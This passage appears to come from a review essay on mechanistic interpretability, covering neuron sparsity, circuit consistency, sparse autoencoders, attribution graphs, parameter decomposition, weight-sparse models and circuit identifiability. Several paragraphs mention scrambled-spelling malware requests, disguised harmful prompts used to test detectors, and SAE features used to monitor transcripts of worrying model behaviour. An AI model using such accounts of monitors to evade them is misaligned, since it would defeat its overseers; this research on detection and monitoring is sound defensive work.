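- Predicted activations, substituted for the real ones where the neuron is strongly active, repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of the most that such a substitution could repair.
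- The descriptions were good enough to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Even a description as vague as "American states" would probably score well for the Colorado neuron. The 73% figure is better evidence, since a vague description would give poor predictions, but it covers only strong activations.

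inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, because Goodfire's figures came from a single one. The question was how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

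| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when more of its neurons are counted. Each layer has one expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left that expert untouched. When these experts' neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire reported. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

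These results weaken the claim of sparsity more than the claim that each neuron has one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if every one of the 286,000 neurons had a clear description, a complete account of one prediction would still be a list far too long to read.

The choice of text may matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks for tests on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A neuron that seems to have one job on ordinary web pages might behave differently in these cases, which are where people most want an explanation. A useful description should also reveal more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

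Older evidence suggests that neurons are the wrong unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that the early architecture was the problem, as he argues about InceptionV1.

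Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise, and that the stream needs compression more. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers, so their outputs can't all be at right angles. Even if every neuron had one job, later parts of the network would read a mixture. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it would explain how neurons could appear to have one job each while the heads and layers that share the stream still interfere.

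### When a neuron fires and what it adds

Part of this disagreement is about words, because a neuron can have a single meaning in one sense but not in another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists several things researchers may mean by the claim: that the neuron fires (becomes strongly active) on a coherent set of inputs, that it has a short description, or that it plays one causal role in the computation.

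*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its output promotes the same name in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so a researcher relying on it would miss what the neuron contributes to the answer.

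The output side is simpler. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), explains that each MLP neuron has one fixed vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. Only the activation changes from prompt to prompt, so a neuron's direct-effect score can vary in size and sign but always refers to the same vector. Its total-effect score may reflect different things on different prompts, because later parts can use the vector differently. Even an attention head's direct-effect score can refer to different vectors, because what the head writes depends on the tokens it attends to.

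A fixed vector could still combine two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even if no single neuron stores a fact.

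### Circuits across examples and across tasks

In May 2026, Li and Subramani added two checks to the usual tests of a circuit. Consistency is whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specificity is whether those parts matter more for that task than for others.

The researchers used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had two to four billion weights each. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every part with EAP-IG and separately with RelP, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They did this twice, first treating whole heads and MLP blocks as the parts (234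 to 1,188 per model) and then single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared this with the average loss on the same task when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits instead:

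specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing another task's circuit

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

So the large parts recur but are barely specific to a task. When EAP-IG is used to find the circuits, removing the one for science questions harms performance on addition about as much as removing the one for addition does. The neurons show the opposite pattern, except that removing the Mary-and-John neurons did not change accuracy on that task.

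Size explains much of the result for large parts. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and some of them are probably useful for almost anything. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 such blocks among its 234 parts, so a circuit of about 23 parts includes most of them. A model that loses most of its MLP blocks will fail at nearly everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Of the three attention heads that made up the rest, one attended mostly to the marker that opens the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task.

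Li and Subramani also removed only the parts that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Removing them usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they belonged to. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive parts eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Tasks may share parts because those parts perform generally useful operations. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium in which the Mary-and-John circuit shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The earlier researchers took this overlap as a sign that the network uses the same procedure for both tasks. Li and Subramani's results weaken that inference, because unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions also share many parts.

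A neuron can have one job and still be reused rarely, so low reuse doesn't show that neurons are polysemantic. For example, a neuron that responds only to Colorado will appear in few of the circuits for science questions, because few of those questions mention Colorado. The neurons that do recur are important. Each appears in at least half of the examples, so at the median reuse they can make up no more than about 0.8% of a model's neurons. Yet removing them lowered accuracy by about 51 points more, on average, than removing random neurons.

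### Blaming or editing one part

A researcher who finds that a network fails at addition without a certain MLP block can't conclude that the block does addition. Removing the block may also ruin every other task, and the researcher can only find out by testing those tasks.

The scoring method also affects which parts are identified as responsible. EAP-IG and RelP scores correlate only weakly (0.36). Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so a circuit depended more on the method than on the task. With both methods, large parts recur and neurons are specific, so those general findings are more secure than any particular list of parts.

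Deleting an attention head or MLP block to remove one unwanted behaviour is likely to harm other behaviours. Li and Subramani warn of the same risk when a method rewrites a weight matrix to change a single fact, since many tasks may use that matrix. They think the risk is lower for methods that only shift a part's activations along one direction.

Smaller parts allow more precise edits, as Shah and colleagues showed by removing eight filters from an image classifier. With neurons, the greater risk is that an edit will miss some of the cases it was meant to change. If an online shop traced one visitor's product ranking to a set of neurons and changed them, the next visitor's ranking could depend on mostly different neurons.

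## Can a network be rewritten in clearer parts?

Attention heads and MLP blocks recur in the circuits of unrelated tasks, while the neurons in a circuit change from one example to the next. Neither makes a convenient unit for attribution, so researchers have looked for better ones. They have trained second networks to convert activations into lists of features, split the weights into new pieces, and trained networks with few connections from the start. But a rewritten network may behave differently from the original, and even if it behaves the same, a score for one of its parts may not apply to the original.

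### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns another network's activations, a vector *x*, into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x′* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is one feature's direction, usually scaled to length 1. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x′*‖² + *λ* · (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

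The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so a person has only a few features to examine per token. The researcher chooses *λ*, and a higher value leaves fewer features but makes the reconstruction worse.

If networks store features in superposition, which Cammarata disputes, an SAE could in principle separate them. The two-neuron network in the previous section stored three features as directions 120 degrees apart. An SAE with those three directions would represent the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as feature 2 alone. A researcher could then subtract that direction to remove feature 2 without weakening feature 1.

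But the penalty distorts the translation. If feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − *f*)² + *λf*. The minimum is at *f* = 1 − *λ*/2, so with *λ* = 0.2 the SAE gives the feature a strength of 0.9. The distortion is more serious when features 1 and 2 occur together and produce the activations (0.5, 0.87). Listing both features incurs a penalty of about 2*λ*. An SAE with room for a fourth feature could give this combination its own direction and incur a penalty of only *λ*, although the network never stored the combination as a separate feature.

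A low reconstruction error can't rule out such mistakes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real networks may differ from the synthetic data, but nobody has a list of those networks' true features to check against.

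### Replacing the MLPs with features

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder has a similar structure and penalty, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

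estimated MLP output at layer *ℓ* = sum over layers *k* ≤ *ℓ* of *D*(*k*→*ℓ*) · *f*(*k*)

Here *f*(*k*) lists the feature strengths at layer *k*, and the columns of *D*(*k*→*ℓ*) are the vectors that those features add at layer *ℓ*.

Ameisen and colleagues call a model in which the features replace every MLP a replacement model, and it loses much of the original's behaviour. With ten million features trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. They chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, even thirty million features left a reconstruction error of about 22%.

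To study a single prompt, the researchers correct these errors by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and the estimate. This difference appears in their results as an "error node". They also hold the attention shares and the rescaling divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it would do so however bad the features were, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

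Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes the connections between features linear. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*,

edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The weight combines all the routes from *s* to *t* that don't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. The weights of the edges into *t* add up to its input before the threshold that decides whether it is active. An attribution graph maps these edges from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts of the graph. This usually removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

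### From Dallas to Austin

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state or has memorised the answer.

They labelled the features in the attribution graph and grouped similar ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". They also found a shortcut to the answer that operates alongside these two steps.

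They then tested the diagram by changing features in Haiku itself.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The features for naming a capital weaken, while "Texas" stays much the same |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model's completion is no longer a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

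The last test is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce "Sacramento". The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

The suppression tests are cruder because Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their usual activation, although these features are never negative in a normal run. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, reversing the sign of a feature that is inactive on the comparison prompt amounts to a dose of −3, and their straight-line law already fails beyond −1. Some of the agreement between the tests and the graph is also guaranteed, because the method prevents features in the altered layers from responding in ways the graph omits. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

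"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave its researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure based on their own judgement rather than a test. The published examples come from those successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. On one example prompt for the 18-layer model, paths from the prompt's tokens accounted for 61% of the influence on the output, and the rest started at error nodes. The errors can also hide the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph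 could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Fixed attention patterns leave a different gap: the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. Haiku correctly chose B when asked which of three years the Second World War ended in. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to the letter B in the prompt. It omitted how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that information affected the answer through attention.

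A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain attention patterns through pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. This only partly closes the gap. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the resulting explanations are usually not simple, because the computation is spread across several heads.

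The features may be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as they trained larger transcoders, an effect known as feature splitting. Researchers then have to group features by hand, so a group's score depends partly on their choices.

A replacement can also match every output and still work differently. The network *y* = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1) from the earlier sections had only two kinds of input, one with both parts at 1 and one with both at −1. The simpler formula *y* = ReLU(*h*₁) gives the same output on both. But when both parts are 1, setting *h*₂ to zero reduces the original's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the replacement's unchanged, so the replacement gives the wrong score for *h*₂.

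Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by making the same changes in the corrected replacement and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The differences grew over the following layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more in larger transcoders. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

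A feature's score can therefore be exact or only a prediction, depending on where researchers measure it. They can add or subtract the feature's direction in the original network and record what happens, as with any other part. An edge in the graph describes the replacement model, so researchers need to test it before treating it as a fact about the original. More people can now run these tests because several groups have built versions of the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

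### SAEs on practical tasks

An imperfect translation might still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which score a prompt by taking a weighted sum of the network's activations. Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, so it finds one direction for one chosen concept, whereas an SAE learns all its features without labels.

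The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. Working with Gemma 2 9B, they used about 4,000 examples for training and 3,850 for the main test, which included new tricks for disguising harmful requests and new harmless prompts that looked harmful.

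The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could separate the training examples well. A combination of about twenty could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. These did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent, so the choice of features can't be the whole explanation. The model might also lack a single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as designed while the probe combines many concepts.

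The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research but did not call SAEs useless. In their own project, SAE features revealed that the harmful and harmless examples came in different formats, which a detector could have used to tell them apart. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of classification tasks. SAEs sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple alternatives also matched SAEs at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a stronger method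 for comparison. The two projects are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

The best defence of SAEs is that they should be tested on finding unknown concepts rather than detecting known ones. Anyone with labelled examples can train a probe to detect a known concept, but a researcher who doesn't know what to look for has no labels. Anthropic uses SAEs for this kind of search, and according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), they have become valuable for studying safety-related behaviour. Its researchers start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly, look at which features were active, and use those features to monitor other transcripts. Smith and colleagues had also expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

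Anthropic also reports that a short transcript can activate thousands of features, many of which concern only grammar or wording. In one experiment, an SAE trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation produced a much shorter list. A language model judge preferred the shorter list as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. But it identified the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with that list, compared with 95% with ordinary features. The experiment compared two kinds of SAE, so it doesn't answer the criticism that simpler methods might do as well.

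Google DeepMind's team has since moved further away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a shift towards safety problems in current models, using measurable tasks to check whether a method helps.

### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders add a second network that may not work like the original. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the original weights into pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes three aims: the pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each piece should be simple.

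Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weight matrix is the sum of one piece that does the doubling and another that does the tripling. On the input (1, 0), the tripling piece outputs zero, so a researcher could remove it, fully or partly, without changing the layer's output. In a real network, the useful pieces rarely correspond to single coordinates, so a training process has to find them.

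Apollo Research tested the first of these methods on toy networks, small enough for the researchers to know what mechanisms it should find. The method mostly separated these mechanisms, but it needed a lot of tuning and mixed some of them together.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), half of them at Goodfire, applied a newer version to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix as

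*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far the input points along *v* and adds that amount of *u* to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces do not account for.

A helper network gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers then multiply the piece by a number *m*, which can lie anywhere from *g* to 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 can be at any strength. Training adjusts the pieces and the helper network so that

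- the network's output changes little when *m* is random,
- the output also changes little when a search algorithm picks the most damaging values of *m*,
- few pieces are important for each token,
- each piece is important for few tokens, and
- Δ is small.

Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be an easier test, but it can miss pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay about the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is removed, so they count both pieces as important. This requirement also discourages feature splitting. When they allowed eight times as many pieces, the number their method used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost all their extra features.

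The model had four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text when various sets of pieces replaced its weight matrices. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same prediction error.

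| Version | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the model typically gives the right next token about a fifth less probability. This undoes most of the benefit of training. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one earlier result to compare with, in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE made the model perform as if it had received 10% of its training. That comparison is rough because the models are so different.

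The decomposition is much less robust to the most damaging combinations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths and 40 after 320 steps, when the output had little to do with the original. The search could alter only pieces the method had marked as less than fully important, so some of these pieces clearly matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't necessary, since an extreme search can exploit tiny effects that wouldn't arise in practice, but they say they would like more robustness than they have.

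### The princess's crown

The same problem appears in individual explanations. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would produce this prediction and found six were enough. Some pass on the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the others respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

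The six-piece explanation is readable but incomplete, because the pieces promote "her" without holding back other predictions. When the researchers let the search algorithm set the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included this harder test kept 150 pieces, and the probability was 0.443 under the most damaging strengths. The researchers traced the two main paths through this larger graph but did not try to understand all of it.

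Bushnaq and colleagues believe many published circuits have the same weakness, because the usual tests replace everything outside the circuit in just one way.

Because the pieces add up to the original weights, removing one gives another set of weights for the same network. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of removing a piece directly in the original network. For example, removing one piece from the last attention layer changed the top prediction from "her" to "his".

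Some operations that the pieces reveal are also hard to assign to a single head. Like many models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. But one pair of pieces in the same layer produces attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, and removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated that attention in all of those heads. Removing the previous-token head would have eliminated only part of this behaviour.

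The attribution graphs are less complete than the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues concede nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone. An edge gives the strength of one piece's influence on another for one prompt, but not the rule that relates them, so it can't show what would happen if the first piece's value changed a lot. The edges are also based on gradients, which can underestimate an effect that levels off. The researchers say they have traced some of the information that moves through the network but have not yet explained its computation.

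*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also reports an attempt to edit the model by hand. The researchers chose a piece involved in completing emoticons and changed it so that the model would write "o" after a colon. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved a better balance between the intended change and side effects. The researchers had also picked an easy case. Their online summary describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models that people care about, but the published evidence so far comes from small ones.

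### Training a network to have few connections

The remaining option is to train a network that is easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. They set most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

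They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary models with the same prediction error. Removing the circuit from the full network severely damaged performance on the task, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

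The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. Researchers can describe every step of this circuit, but nobody has done that for the Mary-and-John circuit.

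Another circuit led to a prediction about the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens. A long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the full model did often close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Ordinary models of similar ability also made this mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

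These examples are favourable because the researchers picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple. Each circuit took about a day to interpret. The bracket-counting circuit uses only six channels, but they have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be difficult to find without starting from a specific task. In harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's stricter test of single weights also left most weights unexplained in networks of this kind.

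Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is held constant, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits clear beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

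A neuron's attribution score in a sparse network describes the network that produced the output, not a replacement model that might misrepresent it. However, the sparse network is rarely the one people want to explain. An online shop could train a sparse ranking model and trace its ranking scores more easily, but the results would not show why the shop's existing model ranks products as it does.

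The OpenAI researchers have tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training the sparse model with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. When they translated this change back to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

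Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so this approach brings back the translation problem. In the experiments, some changes have the expected effect in both models, but this doesn't show that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

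## Is there one correct attribution, and how would anyone know it had been found?

Two conflicting explanations of how a network works may pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every rival.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Suppose a network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and has to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is 1. The network has four neurons and outputs "yes" if *h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄ is greater than ½.

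| *a*, *b* | *h*₁ (either is 1) | *h*₂ (both are 1) | *h*₃ (only *a* is 1) | *h*₄ (only *b* is 1) | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If a researcher sets *h*₃ and *h*₄ to zero, the other two neurons still give the right answer on every input, by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. If the researcher sets *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero instead, the remaining pair also gives the right answer, by checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. Six of the 16 possible sets of neurons are perfectly faithful by this test. Preferring the smallest set doesn't single out one attribution, because these two pairs are the same size and use different methods.

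In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network's behaviour in networks small enough to search completely. One network trained on XOR contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The researchers found 45,543 ways to interpret these circuits as sets of logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its variables. To test a match, a researcher replaces those neurons' activations with their activations from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect accuracy.

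The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement. In the four-neuron example, four of the six faithful sets are just one of the pairs with extra neurons added. But removing such sets still doesn't leave a single answer. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in the field, many incompatible circuits remained in Méloux and colleagues' study even among the faithful and minimal ones.

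### Asking the network more questions

Another test is to force a neuron on instead of removing it. On the input (0, 0), forcing *h*₃ to 1 raises the total from 0 to 1 and changes the network's answer to yes. If the circuit contained only *h*₁ and *h*₂, the answer would not change, so this test rules that circuit out. Similar tests on the other neurons leave only the full set of four, so the network uses both methods.

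*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a simpler network, in which two parts each copy the input and either copy is enough to produce the output. It also proves that if some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. But it is hard to know which questions to add, because in a large network with dormant backups, a researcher can run thousands of interventions without trying the combination that would reveal a backup.

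### Multiple realizability

More interventions may show which parts affect the output, but arguably they can't always show which algorithm those parts carry out. Philosophers of mind use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or run the same program. So a researcher who knows a network's algorithm can't infer from it which neurons carry it out. The same neurons can also fit several algorithms, depending on how the researcher translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and this is a worse problem for attribution.

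*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that computes *x* − *x* + *x*. The network outputs its input, but either the first *x* or the last could be described as passing the input through while the other two terms cancel out. Measuring the terms more precisely would not help us choose between these descriptions.

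An apparent explanation can also come from the chosen translation between network and algorithm rather than from the network itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues in which methods for matching networks to algorithms produced explanations even for random networks. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, such as straight-line directions in the activations. This restriction is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what counts as an explanation, and it may still leave several candidates.

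### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply, which is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, whether or not others do so equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view but adds a condition. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how they count errors. They can then score an explanation *e* by

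*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer to *q* according to *e*)

where *D* measures how far apart the answers are. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest score. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

Someone who believes that a network really runs one particular algorithm could reject this view, but they would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so identifiability matters to them too.

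For component attribution, asking a precise question removes part of the problem. The effect of replacing head 9.9's output with a stated value, on stated prompts, is a single number. The claim that the network selects the name in head 9.9 is broader, and other explanations may fit the same number. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Either pair of neurons in the XOR network is enough to predict its answers, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both pairs, because removing only one leaves the answers unchanged.

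### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Méloux and colleagues could search their networks completely because the networks were tiny. A network with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

A problem with many candidate solutions can still be easy, because a method might be able to skip almost all of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated whether such a method could exist for multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a part. They call a circuit sufficient if it still gives the same output as the whole network after all the other neurons are removed.

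Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is provably NP-hard, even for a single input. A method whose running time grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size would lead to similarly fast methods for a great many other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Limiting the number of layers or the size of the circuit doesn't remove the difficulty.

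Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem even harder. A researcher can test a proposed circuit on one input with a single run, but the number of possible inputs usually grows exponentially with the number of input neurons.

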